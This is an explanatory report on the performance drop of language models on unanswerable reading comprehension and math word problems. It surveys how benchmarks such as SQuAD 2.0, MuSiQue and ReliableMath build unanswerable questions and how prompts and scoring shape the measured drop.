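# The drop in performance on unanswerable questions in reading comprehension and mathematical word problems: how large it is across model families, and why it occurs

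## What an unanswerable question is and what the drop measures

Reading comprehension and mathematical word problems are two standard tests of language models, the text-trained programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In a reading comprehension test, the model receives a passage and a question about it. In a word problem, it receives a few sentences containing quantities and has to calculate another quantity from them. In most such tests every question has an answer, but people may ask chatbots questions that can't be answered from the information given. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give at a prescribed 5 mg per kilogram but leaves out the dog's weight. The model should ask for the weight. Researchers have therefore added questions whose answers can't be determined to both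 kinds of test, and models often do worse on them than on the ordinary questions. The drop is the difference between the success rates on ordinary and unanswerable questions.

### How a small change removes the answer

The first example comes from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that mixes answerable questions with unanswerable ones that look similar. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) includes a passage on American conservation law that mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting right and gray whales and, just after it, the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A reader can learn from the passage what the treaty prohibited, but not what it was called. A hasty reader asked for the treaty's name may still answer "Bald Eagle Protection Act" because it is a name and appears nearby.

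The word problem comes from *TreeCut* (Ouyang, 2025). A burger costs 14 dollars, three scrambled eggs together cost 4 dollars less than two burgers, and a BLT sandwich costs 13 dollars less than three scrambled eggs. The task is to find the price of the sandwich. Two burgers cost 28 dollars, so three eggs cost 24 and the sandwich costs 11. Deleting the sentence that relates the eggs to the burgers leaves one equation with two unknowns, the price of an egg and the price of the sandwich. The sandwich costs 11 dollars if an egg costs 8, and 14 if an egg costs 9, and the problem doesn't contain enough information to determine which is correct.

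Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, define answerability using F(c, q), the set of answers that the context c supports for the question q. The question is answerable if this set has exactly one member, and unanswerable if it has none or several. The set is empty for the treaty's name and has many members for the sandwich without its egg sentence. It is also empty when a problem's conditions contradict each other or when the problem requires an undefined operation such as division by zero, which *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* uses for its mathematical test pairs (2026). Further information would make only some of these questions answerable, so Kirichenko and colleagues separate questions whose context lacks a key detail from questions to which nobody knows the answer. A problem with a missing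 premise, meaning an omitted condition that it needs for a unique answer, is of the first kind.

The line between answerable and unanswerable questions is less sharp in ordinary language than in arithmetic. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage stating that Ali lives in Paris and a question asking in which country. It classes the passage as insufficient because there is a Paris in Texas, but as sufficient if the passage adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend. Many readers would answer "France" even without the added detail. A test with strict labels counts that answer as a failure, so part of any measured drop depends on how much inference the test's makers allow.

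### Missing information, missing ability and outside knowledge

A model can fail on a question even when the given information determines the answer. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, separate such limits of ability from what they call objective unsolvability. A maze with every route blocked has no solution, whereas a long maze with an open route has one but may be too hard for a small model. They train models to label the two cases differently. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, similarly sorts questions into those a model answers correctly, those it answers wrongly although an answer exists, and those it should not have attempted. Better arithmetic corrects wrong sums but does not stop a model from inventing premises.

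Testing a model on the answerable version of a problem helps distinguish a failure to recognise that the other version is unanswerable from an inability to do the underlying reasoning. On Ouyang's longest problems, GPT-4o solved 84% of the answerable versions in early 2025 but recognised only 39% of the unanswerable ones, so its trouble with the latter was clearly not the arithmetic. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, solved 5% of the same answerable problems and recognised 16% of the unanswerable ones. The 16% means little, because a model that cannot follow a chain of prices is unlikely to notice where the chain breaks.

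Outside knowledge causes a different confusion, because a model can answer correctly even when the passage doesn't contain the answer. If the sentence naming the capital is deleted from a passage about France, a model asked for the capital still replies "Paris." Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 gave correct answers 35–62% of the time when the context was insufficient.

Whether "Paris" counts as a failure depends on the definition. *When to Speak, When to Abstain* (2024) defines a question as unanswerable only if neither the context nor the model's training supplies the answer, so "Paris" is a good reply. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, instruct models to use only the passage, and they count the same reply as leakage of internal knowledge. The passage-only definition makes it easier to compare model families because each question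 has the same label for every model. Under the other definition, a question can be answerable for a large model and unanswerable for a small one.

Deleting information also has a drawback, which *Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) illustrates. They took puzzles from a linguistics olympiad, in which the solver works out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few translated sentences, and deleted one sentence from each. In a puzzle on Pali, for instance, only one sentence contains *hoti*, "is", and two of the questions need that word. Three leading models were told to abstain when information was lacking, but they rarely did and often still answered correctly. They may have known some Pali, remembered the published puzzle, or guessed well from what was left. Majmudar and Filatova warn that a deletion test is not meaningful when prior knowledge overlaps with the content.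 Word problems with invented prices, such as the one about Ouyang's sandwich, mostly avoid this problem because a model can't already know the missing price. If the number is deleted from a well-known textbook problem, however, a model may remember it.

### The rates and the drop

This report relies mainly on four quantities. An abstention here is any reply without a definite answer, whether it is "I don't know", a statement of what information is missing or a request for that information.

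- Answerable accuracy = correct answers to answerable questions ÷ all answerable questions
- Abstention recall = abstentions on unanswerable questions ÷ all unanswerable questions
- False abstention rate = abstentions on answerable questions ÷ all answerable questions
- Drop = answerable accuracy − abstention recall, in percentage points

Whatever abstention recall leaves over, up to 100%, is the share of unsupported answers, that is, definite answers to unanswerable questions.

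Suppose three models take a test with 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions. The first usually answers. The second is equally good at answering but abstains at random half the time. The third always abstains.

| Invented model | Answerable: correct / wrong / abstained | Unanswerable: abstained / answered | Answerable accuracy | Abstention recall | False abstention | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
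| Usually answers | 80 / 15 / 5 | 50 / 50 | 80% | 50% | 5% | 30 |
| Tosses a coin | 40 / 10 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 40% | 50% | 50% | −10 |
| Always abstains | 0 / 0 / 100 | 100 / 0 | 0% | 100% | 100% | −100 |

Ranking these models by the drop alone, smallest first, would put the useless one on top. Negative drops also occur in practice. In late 2025, Peng and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 at a low reasoning setting on a set of puzzles and competition mathematics. It scored 45.9% on solvable problems and 66.6% on unsolvable ones, a drop of −20.7 points. The small Qwen3-1.7B solved none of their easy mazes but flagged 85.6% of the blocked ones as unsolvable. A drop of zero doesn't by itself mean that a model performs well either. On Ouyang's longest problems, Qwen2.5 7B scored 7% on both the answerable and the unanswerable ones.

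Abstention recall alone is also misleading. The first two invented models both have a recall of 50%, and only the false abstention rate shows that the coin-tossing model abstains at random, regardless of the question. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) report a milder case in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, which tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. After they replaced the correct option with a wrong one, the model they list as ChatGPT Astra abstained 74.1% of the time, the highest rate of the eight. But it had already abstained 63.0% of the time when the correct option was present, so removing that option raised its abstention rate by 11.1 points.

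Some researchers combine the two rates into one score. *Dr. No* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, uses the harmonic mean, 2ar ÷ (a + r), where a is answerable accuracy and r is abstention recall. The invented models score 61.5, 44.4 and 0, which is the right order, but a single score doesn't show which of the two rates is low.

Terms vary between papers, which matters when copying a figure. Zhang and colleagues call abstention recall "abstention accuracy", and *Abstain-R1* (2026) calls it "refusal rate on unanswerable questions". Wilcox and colleagues use the term "abstention recall" but also count wrong answers to answerable questions in the denominator, so the first invented model would get 50 ÷ (50 + 50 + 15), or 43%, instead of 50%.

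### Three comparisons that papers call a drop

The oldest comparison is between a test in which every question has an answer and a test that includes unanswerable questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues trained the same system design for each. Their best system scored 85.8 F1 on the all-answerable SQuAD 1.1 and 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions, a fall of 19.5 points. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words, and abstaining on an unanswerable question earns full marks. Since 4,332 of the 8,862 questions in the SQuAD 2.0 test were unanswerable, a program that always abstained would have scored 48.9.

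A fall of this kind is normally smaller than the drop as defined above. If u is the share of unanswerable questions, the score is a on the all-answerable test and (1 − u)a + ur on the mixed test. The difference is u(a − r), which is u times the drop. If half the questions were unanswerable, the first invented model would go from 80% to 65%, a fall of 15 points, although its drop is 30. This calculation assumes that a is the same on both tests, but it may be lower on the mixed test because a system that is allowed to abstain will sometimes abstain on answerable questions.

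The mixed score also doesn't show how a system did on each type of question. A system would score 66.3 if it kept its 85.8 on answerable questions and abstained on about 46% of the unanswerable ones. It would get the same score if it fell to 60 on answerable questions and abstained on about 73% of the unanswerable ones. The comparison therefore measures the overall drop, but not whether it came from unsupported answers or false abstention.

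Scoring the answerable and unanswerable halves of the mixed test separately removes that difficulty. *SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) reports the counts for 10,000 SQuAD 2.0 questions. Claude Opus 4.6 matched a reference answer on 3,937 of 4,990 answerable questions (78.9%) and abstained on 4,584 of 5,010 unanswerable ones (91.5%). The drop is therefore −12.6 points, meaning the model scored higher on the unanswerable questions. However, 888 of its 1,053 misses on answerable questions were counted as misses only because the answer didn't match a reference word for word.

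The two halves contain different questions, so a difference in performance between them does not establish that missing information caused it. The unanswerable questions may be longer, odder or about other subjects. Wagner tested how easily the two kinds can be distinguished in SelfAware, a collection of questions without passages whose unanswerable items tend towards the philosophical. A simple classifier given only the words of each question, and no model's reply, told them apart with a score of 0.87, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model could do well on such a test by declining to answer questions that sound philosophical.

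Matched pairs address this by keeping the question the same. Zhang and colleagues gave 39 models each question twice, once with a passage containing the key fact and once after removing, replacing or blurring that fact. If a model's behaviour differs between the two versions across many questions, the edited fact is the likely reason.

Pairs also allow a stricter score, the share of pairs in which the model answers the complete version correctly and abstains on the incomplete one. Averaged over four sets of passages, Gemma 4 31B had an answerable accuracy of 76.5% and an abstention recall of 77.0%, so it showed almost no drop, but it handled both versions correctly in only 57.6% of pairs. This share can't be calculated from the two separate rates. If a model has rates of 80% and 50%, for example, the share could be anywhere from 30% to 50%.

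A matched pair works only if the edit makes the question unanswerable. In 7 of the 53 puzzles that Majmudar and Filatova examined, no single deletion removed a word that any question needed, so the "unanswerable" version would still have been answerable. Researchers also choose what to delete, so the results do not measure how often real users leave out something essential. A failed pair also does not show whether the model overlooked the gap or noticed it and answered anyway, which Gu and colleagues observed in the written working of some models.

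## Making an unanswerable version of a question

Researchers can make an unanswerable question by changing the question or the text, or they can collect real questions that turn out to have no answer. The choice affects how large the drop looks. In 2018 Rajpurkar and colleagues trained and tested one system design on three kinds of unanswerable question. Its score ranged from 67.6 to 89.6 F1, with the same answerable test questions each time.

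### Writing questions that a passage almost answers

Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, wrote all 53,775 of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues required each question to be relevant to the passage, and the passage to contain a plausible wrong answer. They wanted to prevent two shortcuts that earlier tests allowed. A program could reject a question because it shared few words with the passage, without understanding either. It could also reject "What company was founded in 1992?" if the passage mentioned no company. In one earlier dataset, 65% of the unanswerable questions had no candidate answer of the right type.

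The crowdworkers wrote up to five unanswerable questions for each paragraph of Wikipedia articles, using existing answerable questions as models. In an example from their instructions, a passage quotes the United Nations Development Programme's description of decentralisation and also mentions local government. Asking what decentralisation is "according to the local government" produces an unanswerable question, and the UN description is the plausible wrong answer.

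Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of the finished questions and sorted them by what made them unanswerable.

| Type of change | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Name, number or date swapped | The passage gives a projection from a third report; the question asks about the fourth | 21% |
| Opposite word | An extinction let rainforests spread; the question asks what made them decline | 20% |
| Mutually exclusive wording | A broadcaster waived a charge for some subscribers; the question asks what it gave away unconditionally | 15% |
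| Negation added or removed | Pharmacies outsource some work; the question asks what they have never outsourced | 9% |
| Impossible condition | An army left a city and came back; the question asks when it left for good | 4% |
| Other unstated information | The passage names the germ behind the Black Death; the question asks who discovered it | 24% |
| Answerable after all | | 7% |

In the first four types, which make up 65% of the sample, the passage answers a slightly different question from the one asked, so a system has to detect that two phrases don't match. With the owner's question about a dog's prednisone dose, the model instead has to detect that a number it needs is missing. A high score on SQuAD 2.0 is therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles word problems with missing conditions.

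A second group of crowdworkers answered the test questions without knowing which ones were unanswerable. The majority answer, chosen from an average of 4.8 per question, scored 89.5 F1, compared with 66.3 for the best system.

Rajpurkar and colleagues also tried two automatic methods to find out whether human writers were worth the expense. One took a question from another paragraph of the same article, choosing one whose vocabulary overlapped with the new paragraph's. The other used a program to replace names and numbers in answerable questions with similar ones, and nouns and adjectives with their opposites. They trained and tested each system separately on each kind of unanswerable question, with about as many unanswerable test questions as answerable ones.

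| System (2018) | Human-written, F1 | Borrowed, F1 | Rule-based edits, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF-No-Answer | 62.6 | 76.6 | 84.8 |
| DocumentQA | 64.8 | 79.2 | 84.8 |
| DocumentQA with ELMo | 67.6 | 83.0 | 89.6 |

Only half of the questions were unanswerable, so the 22-point gap between the best system's highest and lowest scores could correspond to a difference of up to about 44 points in abstention recall.

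These systems chose a span, or stretch of the passage, according to how well it fitted the question, which explains much of the pattern. On a test where every question has an answer, a system can choose the best-fitting span, even if it fits badly, without checking whether the passage supports it. The 2018 systems also estimated the probability that a question had no answer and abstained above a threshold. No span fits a borrowed question well, and the poor fit is a sign that the question may have no answer. But "Bald Eagle Protection Act" fits the question about the whaling treaty well, so a system can reject it only by checking whether the passage gives it as the treaty's name.

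The errors fit this explanation. When the best system wrongly answered an unanswerable question, its answer exactly matched the planted phrase 54.9% of the time. The figure for people was 46.4%, so the planted phrases misled them too. The rule-based edits probably failed to mislead the systems because the systems had trained on questions made by the same few fixed rules.

These scores are out of date because the systems predate today's chatbots. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 abstained on 91.5% of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions. But the comparison still shows that two tests can differ in difficulty even when both contain unanswerable questions.

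Even human-written questions vary in difficulty. In *Revealing Weaknesses of Vietnamese Language Models Through Unanswerable Questions*, Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) trained four small models on a Vietnamese reading test whose writers had turned answerable questions into unanswerable ones. For example, if a passage reported that parts of the Berlin Wall fell on a certain day, the altered question asked when the wall had collapsed completely. The models abstained on 51–76% of the unanswerable questions in that test. Tran and colleagues then wrote 280 new pairs of questions about health news. To make sure that writers read the passage properly, they first had to answer the original question correctly without seeing the reference answer. The models abstained on only 34–43% of the new unanswerable questions.

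They attribute much of the fall to the better questions, and point out that the models still did well on the answerable ones, where the best model, XLM-RoBERTa, scored 81.8 F1. But all four models also abstained less on answerable questions in the new set. XLM-RoBERTa's false abstention rate fell from 11.2% to 5.0%, which suggests that the unfamiliar news text made it more likely to answer any question. The mix of changes also differed. The older test consisted largely of swapped names and ordinary words, while the new one had 40 questions of each of seven types. Two multilingual models each answered 22.5% of the new questions with a swapped name, but 62.5% of those with an altered adverbial clause, which might give a time or a reason. A test's overall recall therefore depends on how many questions of each type it includes.

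### Removing the paragraph that holds the answer

*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) makes a question unanswerable by changing the text and keeping the question the same. Its questions take two to four steps to answer. For "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?", a reader has to find the first president, Sam Nujoma, and then his successor, Hifikepunye Pohamba. The answerable version comes with 20 paragraphs, some of which contain the facts for each step, while the rest are distractors.

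To make the unanswerable version, a program picks one step at random and ensures that no paragraph contains the step's answer. If it picks the first step here, no paragraph may mention Sam Nujoma. Deleting only the paragraph known to support the step would be riskier, because another might contain the same fact. The program otherwise assembles the paragraphs as before, so a shorter text doesn't reveal which version is unanswerable. One of the researchers checked 50 examples and agreed with the label on 45.

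A multi-step question can stay answerable after such a removal if the last step doesn't really depend on the earlier ones. Trivedi and colleagues give an example from an older dataset, a question asking for the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. The accompanying text mentions only one person known for a satirical novel, so a reader could find the right book without learning who wrote *Armageddon in Retrospect*. The question would still be answerable if that fact were removed.

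To fix this, they hid the linking name in the later step, which turns "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" into a question about an unnamed person, and tested whether trained models could still find the answer. They discarded the step if the models did too well, and kept only 26.5% of the candidates. The filter's quality depends on the models used, though, and a 2026 model may find shortcuts that a 2021 model missed. It may well also be able to name Namibia's leaders without reading anything.

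The scoring also discourages guessing. A system scores zero on a pair if it misjudges whether the text is sufficient in either version, so a system that always answers or always abstains scores zero overall. If the system judges both versions correctly, it gets the score of its answer to the answerable one.

### Collecting questions that turn out to have no answer

A dataset can include unanswerable questions without anyone writing them deliberately, because people ask many questions that a given document doesn't answer. Natural Questions consists of real Google searches, and TyDi QA consists of questions that speakers of 11 languages wrote because they wanted to know the answer. Annotators looked for an answer to each question in a Wikipedia page and found none for 50% of the training questions in Natural Questions and 60% in TyDi QA.

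To find out why, Asai and Choi (2020, *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*) examined 800 such questions, 450 from Natural Questions and 350 from five of TyDi QA's languages. The last column of the table gives the share of each kind in Natural Questions that ETC, a strong reading system of the time, wrongly treated as answerable.

| Why the annotators recorded no answer | Natural Questions | TyDi QA, range over five languages | ETC's error rate |
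|---|---|---|---|
| A factual question paired with the wrong page | 25% | 50–74% | 24.1% |
| Needs a longer explanation than any one paragraph gives | 20% | 0–11% | 22.9% |
| Needs facts from several paragraphs or pages | 6% | 0–32% | 18.5% |
| Vague, subjective or not really a question | 38% | 2–14% | 7.2% |
| Rests on a false premise | 3% | 0–6% | 14.3% |
| The answer was there, but the annotators missed it | 8% | 1–18% | 48.6% |

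The largest group in Natural Questions was also the easiest to recognise. It includes searches such as "the judds love can build a bridge album", which names an album but asks nothing about it, so a model can abstain without reading the page. Factual questions paired with the wrong page were harder, for much the same reason as the planted answers in SQuAD 2.0. For example, the system answered "Billy Joel" when it was asked who sang "Angel of My Life" and given a page about Billy Joel's song "My Life".

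Some of the labels no longer suit current models. The questions in the second and third rows of the table, 26% of the Natural Questions sample, count as unanswerable partly because the rules required the answer to come from a single paragraph. One example is how many Indian states have an international border. A chatbot can combine facts from several paragraphs, so it might give a correct and supported answer that the test would count as a failure. Models can also answer from memory. Kirichenko and colleagues left a version of Natural Questions out of their benchmark because they found that many of its questions could be answered without the passage.

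Asai and Choi also measured how well answerability can be predicted from a question's wording. They trained a classifier on the questions alone and compared it with systems that also read the text.

| Accuracy at predicting answerability | Natural Questions | TyDi QA | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the commoner label | 58.9% | 58.2% | 50.0% |
| Question alone | 72.7% | 70.2% | 63.0% |
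| Question and text | 82.5% | 79.4% | 94.1% |

They regard SQuAD 2.0's 63% as a sign that its writers hid the surface cues well, but the wording adds 12 to 14 points over the first row on all three tests. The text adds 31 points on SQuAD 2.0, compared with 9 or 10 on the other two. Differences between the reading systems may account for part of this gap. The vagueness of real questions also contributes, as pairs of human annotators agreed only 78.9% of the time on whether a Natural Questions item was answerable.

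Natural questions are better for estimating how often users will ask something that a document can't answer, but they come without matched answerable versions, so they are a poor way to establish why a model fails.

### Taking information out of a word problem

*Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (Huang, Qin et al., 2025) represents a word problem as A(y | p₁, p₂, …, pₙ), where y is the quantity to find and each p is a condition (premise). The problem is complete if y is well defined and V, the set of values the conditions allow for y, has exactly one member. Deleting a condition either enlarges V or leaves it unchanged, while adding one either shrinks V, possibly to the empty set, or leaves it unchanged.

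Counting equations isn't always enough to determine the size of V. Suppose a shopper spends exactly 7 dollars on pens at 3 dollars each and pencils at 2 dollars each. This gives one equation with two unknowns, but pens and pencils come in whole numbers, so the shopper must have bought one pen and two pencils. A researcher who deletes a condition has to check which answers are still possible given the remaining numbers and any unstated limits.

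A problem from Huang and colleagues can illustrate the main ways to make a question unanswerable. A robot covers 1 kilometre in 2.5 hours, which is a ninth of a metre per second, so it covers 10 metres in 90 seconds.

| Version | Text | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | A robot covers 1 km in 2.5 hours. At that speed it crosses a hallway in 90 seconds. How many metres long is the hallway? | 10 |
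| One condition deleted | A robot covers 1 km in 2.5 hours. How many metres long is the hallway? | Any length |
| All context deleted | How many metres long is the hallway? | Any length |
| Goal removed | A robot covers 1 km in 2.5 hours. At that speed it crosses a hallway in 90 seconds. | Nothing to find |
| Contradiction added | The complete problem, plus: The hallway is 12 metres long. | None |

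**Deleting one condition** leaves a problem that still looks normal. The shortened version mentions a distance and a time, and a careless solver may use them as if they described the hallway. But if the deleted condition was redundant, the problem is still answerable. If Ouyang's sandwich problem also gave the price of an egg as 8 dollars, the sentence relating eggs to burgers would be unnecessary, and deleting it would leave the answer at 11 dollars. Ouyang avoids this by generating the problems with a program, so their structure is known. UMWP, a collection of existing problems that researchers edited to make them unanswerable, has no built-in guarantee that a deleted condition was necessary.

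Huang and colleagues also started from existing problems to build CRITIC-math, which has 1,311 incomplete test problems. They had the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 split each original into its goal, premises and background detail. They then removed either the goal or one random premise and had the model rewrite the rest as ordinary text. As a check, the model had to confirm that each new problem was incomplete and give at least two ways of understanding it. Three doctoral students reviewed 128 of the problems and disagreed with the model on five.

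Such checks are harder outside arithmetic. Majmudar and Filatova found that deletions had removed a word needed for some question in 46 of their linguistics puzzles. They also gave three models the original puzzles, the answers and the shortened versions, and asked whether the answers could still be worked out. Gemini 3 Flash labelled 33 of the 46 unsolvable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 28, and GPT-5.4 labelled 23. A solver may be able to rebuild a missing word from related forms, so neither the word check nor the models' labels establish whether a puzzle is unsolvable.

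**Deleting all context** is simpler. Kirichenko and colleagues did this to make GSM8K-Abstain from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems. A program selected problems with some text before the final question, kept the originals, and made a copy of each with only the question. This usually removes something essential, but not if the question itself includes all the numbers needed. For example, "Mia likes stationery. If she buys 3 pens at 2 dollars each, how much does she pay?" can still be answered without its first sentence.

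The more common weakness is that the gap is obvious. A crude program could do well by abstaining whenever a problem contains no numbers, without identifying which condition was missing. But obvious gaps don't guarantee abstention, since the three models still rarely abstained when Majmudar and Filatova removed all the examples from their puzzles. Success on GSM8K-Abstain would therefore be only weak evidence that a model can handle subtler gaps, though failure would be a bad sign.

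**Removing the goal** tests something else. The following table shows how often four reasoning models asked for information in 2025 when Huang and colleagues gave them only the text of a problem from MATH 500, a set of competition-style questions. It omits a fifth model, Qwen3 Plus, because its reported rates don't add up to its reported overall accuracy.

| Model | Asked when a premise was missing | Asked when the goal was missing | Asked when the problem was complete |
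|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 21.1% | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| o3-mini | 27.4% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
| Grok 3 mini | 34.2% | 15.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.7 | 33.7% | 12.0% | 0.4% |

All four models asked about a missing goal less often than about a missing premise. Pooling the two kinds of problem would lower DeepSeek R1's rate from 21%, for missing premises alone, to about 15%, so the mix again changes the result. When the prompt invited the models to ask for clarification, the difference disappeared for DeepSeek R1, which asked on 48.7% of the problems of each kind.

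A missing-goal failure may also be less serious. If someone writes only that a bicycle is travelling at 20 feet per minute, converting the speed to 4 inches per second may be unhelpful, but the result is true. When responses from DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 Plus didn't include a question about the missing goal, the written working contained an invented one in more than 90% of cases. An invented goal is a guess about what the user wanted, whereas an invented crossing time for the robot is a made-up fact, which is the usual concern about unsupported answers.

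**Adding a contradiction** keeps all the original information, so a model can't detect the change from a shorter text or a missing number. But people often resolve contradictions sensibly. A reader might take the 12 metres as a correction, or the 90 seconds as a typing error. Answers of 10 and 12 metres are both unsupported, but a model that calculates 10 has failed to compare its result with the stated length, while one that replies "12" may never have done the calculation. The model should point out the conflict rather than ask for missing information, so a scorer that looks only for such requests could miss a good reply.

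### Keeping the original question for comparison

Most of these methods start from an answerable question, so the researcher can keep the original and pair it with the unanswerable version. Testing the model on the original shows whether it could solve the problem at all. The original also makes the edit easier to check, because a reviewer can see exactly what was removed.

Surface cues can remain even in matched pairs. In MuSiQue, both versions have the same question, so a classifier that sees only questions can't do better than chance. When the researcher edits the question, as in the Vietnamese test, odd phrasing may still reveal which version is unanswerable. A word problem with a deleted condition is shorter than its partner, and a model might respond to the abrupt text without working out what is missing.

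Adding a third version of the question, with only an unnecessary sentence removed, can help test whether a model abstains because information is missing or because the text has been disturbed. A model that abstains because information is missing should still answer this version, while one reacting to the disturbance may abstain. Majmudar and Filatova did something similar by making two shortened copies of every puzzle. One lacked the example that the most questions depended on, and the other lacked a randomly chosen example, which was often redundant. Of the puzzles Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered in their original form, it abstained or returned nothing on 10 after the random deletion and 11 after the targeted deletion. Some random deletions also removed essential information, but the similar counts give little evidence that the model's abstentions depended on what was missing.

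The same experiment shows how comparing a puzzle with its altered version can understate the drop in performance. Each puzzle has several questions, and a deleted example may matter to only a few of them. If it affects d of m questions, the puzzle's score can fall by at most d/m. Gemini 3 Flash's average share of correct answers fell only from 73.0% to 66.2% after the targeted deletions. To measure the drop on the affected questions, researchers have to score them separately from the rest.

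## Asking the question and scoring the reply

A model can show a large or small drop on the same problems, depending on the prompt and on which replies count as abstentions. *ReliableMath* (Xue, Zhu et al., 2025) tested ten models on 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 unsolvable versions of them. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 never abstained in its final answers to the unsolvable problems when the prompt asked only for a solution. It abstained on 57% of them when the prompt also allowed it to call a problem unsolvable or say that it didn't know.

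### What the prompt gives away

Prompts range from no mention of unanswerable questions to a strong hint that the question is unanswerable. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) compares four wordings on the ReliableMath problems. The standard prompt asks the model to solve the problem step by step and put the answer in a box. The "aware" prompt lets the model write "unsolvable" in the box instead. The "biased" prompt adds that the problem is very likely unsolvable, and the "conditioned" prompt also gives the reason, either a contradiction or missing information.

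In all seven open-weight models that Xiros and colleagues tested in 2026, stronger hints produced more abstention on unsolvable problems, while false abstention stayed low. But the last two prompts partly reveal the label. About 78% of ReliableMath's problems are unsolvable, so "very likely" is true of this test, though it would be false of most questions people ask. They used the conditioned prompt only on unsolvable problems, so a model that just repeated the hint would get full marks.

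Telling a model that it may abstain is a milder hint, but it still changed Xue and colleagues' results a great deal. The table covers six of their ten models. Its recall figures combine "unsolvable" and "I don't know" replies, which Xue and colleagues count separately.

| Model (2025) | Ordinary prompt: accuracy / recall | Drop | Abstention permitted: accuracy / recall | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
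| DeepSeek R1 | 74.8% / 0.0% | 74.8 | 73.5% / 56.7% | 16.8 |
| o3-mini | 66.4% / 0.1% | 66.4 | 71.6% / 30.2% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 65.5% / 0.1% | 65.4 | 66.5% / 38.6% | 27.8 |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% / 0.1% | 45.9 | 46.0% / 40.5% | 5.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 61.0% / 0.0% | 61.0 | 57.5% / 0.3% | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 49.8% / 0.0% | 49.8 | 50.5% / 2.7% | 47.7 |

With the ordinary prompt, recall was so close to zero that the drop nearly equaled the accuracy, and the model that solved the most problems had the largest drop. With permission to abstain, GPT-4o had the smallest drop, although DeepSeek R1 abstained more often and solved far more of the solvable problems. The permission hardly changed the results of the two 7B models, so its absence from the ordinary prompt was not the only reason they failed to abstain.

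Allowing these models to answer "unsolvable" lowered their accuracy on solvable problems by at most 3.5 points in the table. This drop doesn't measure how often they abstained wrongly, because Xue and colleagues score "unsolvable" on a solvable problem like any other wrong answer. A model that switches from a wrong answer to a wrong abstention therefore keeps the same accuracy.

An ordinary prompt is closer to real use, since a dog owner who forgets to mention the dog's weight won't add that the question may be unanswerable. A prompt that permits abstention is a better test of whether a model can detect that a question is unanswerable. The two prompts measure different things, so a drop from one shouldn't be compared with a drop from the other.

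*When Not to Answer* (Saadat, Sogir et al., 2024) tested four GPT-4 models on 1,000 matched pairs from UMWP, the collection of edited word problems. Each problem became a multiple-choice question with four numerical options and a fifth, "I Don't Know/None of the above". The study compared a basic prompt with four additions to it. Its accuracy figures are easy to misread because they cover both answerable and unanswerable problems, with the fifth option as the right choice for the unanswerable ones.

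| Model (2024) | Basic prompt | Two worked examples | Role of maths expert | Warning about wrong answers | Step-by-step working |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.6% | 75.1% | 77.9% | 75.3% | 85.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 83.3% | 88.8% | 84.4% | 75.7% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4o | 97.7% | 94.4% | 94.9% | 92.4% | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.0% | 68.5% | 65.3% | 70.3% | 65.3% |

No addition to the prompt helped every model, and asking for step-by-step working raised GPT-4's score by 10 points while lowering GPT-4o's by about as much. Saadat and colleagues conclude that prompting does little for abstention, but their basic prompt already told the model to choose the fifth option if a problem lacked information or was unclear. They had no prompt without that instruction for comparison, so they tested only whether extra wording helps a model that already has permission to abstain.

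GPT-4o's 97.7% also limits how large its drop could have been. The halves were equal in size, so its accuracy and recall must average 97.7%, which means neither can be below 95.4% and the drop was at most 4.6 points. However, the problems were easy, and abstention was one of the printed options. The options may have caused errors too. When GPT-4 worked step by step and still answered an unanswerable problem, it chose the original problem's answer 77% of the time. Having that answer among the options may lead a model to alter the question so that the answer fits.

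### Recognising an abstention

The simplest scoring method is to require a fixed phrase and search for it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), a study of five reasoning models, uses a prompt that asks for "I don't know." and an explanation if the question has no answer. A program can easily find the phrase without interpreting the reply. However, it would miss a reply that doesn't follow the format, such as "This depends on the price of an egg", so the score partly measures how well the model follows the format. The method also can't be used with an ordinary prompt, because the prompt has to specify the phrase.

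In *Benchmarking Hallucination in Large Language Models based on Unanswerable Math Word Problem*, which introduced UMWP, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2024) tried to recognise abstentions in free text. They collected 24 typical abstentions from the replies of 31 models, such as "The answer is unknown" and "We are not given enough information". A program cuts each new reply into short overlapping pieces and compares their meaning with the 24 sentences using SimCSE, a model that turns text into vectors. If any similarity reaches 0.75, the reply counts as an abstention. Otherwise, the program looks for an algebraic expression such as x/2 + 40, on the assumption that a variable left in the answer means the model has detected a missing value.

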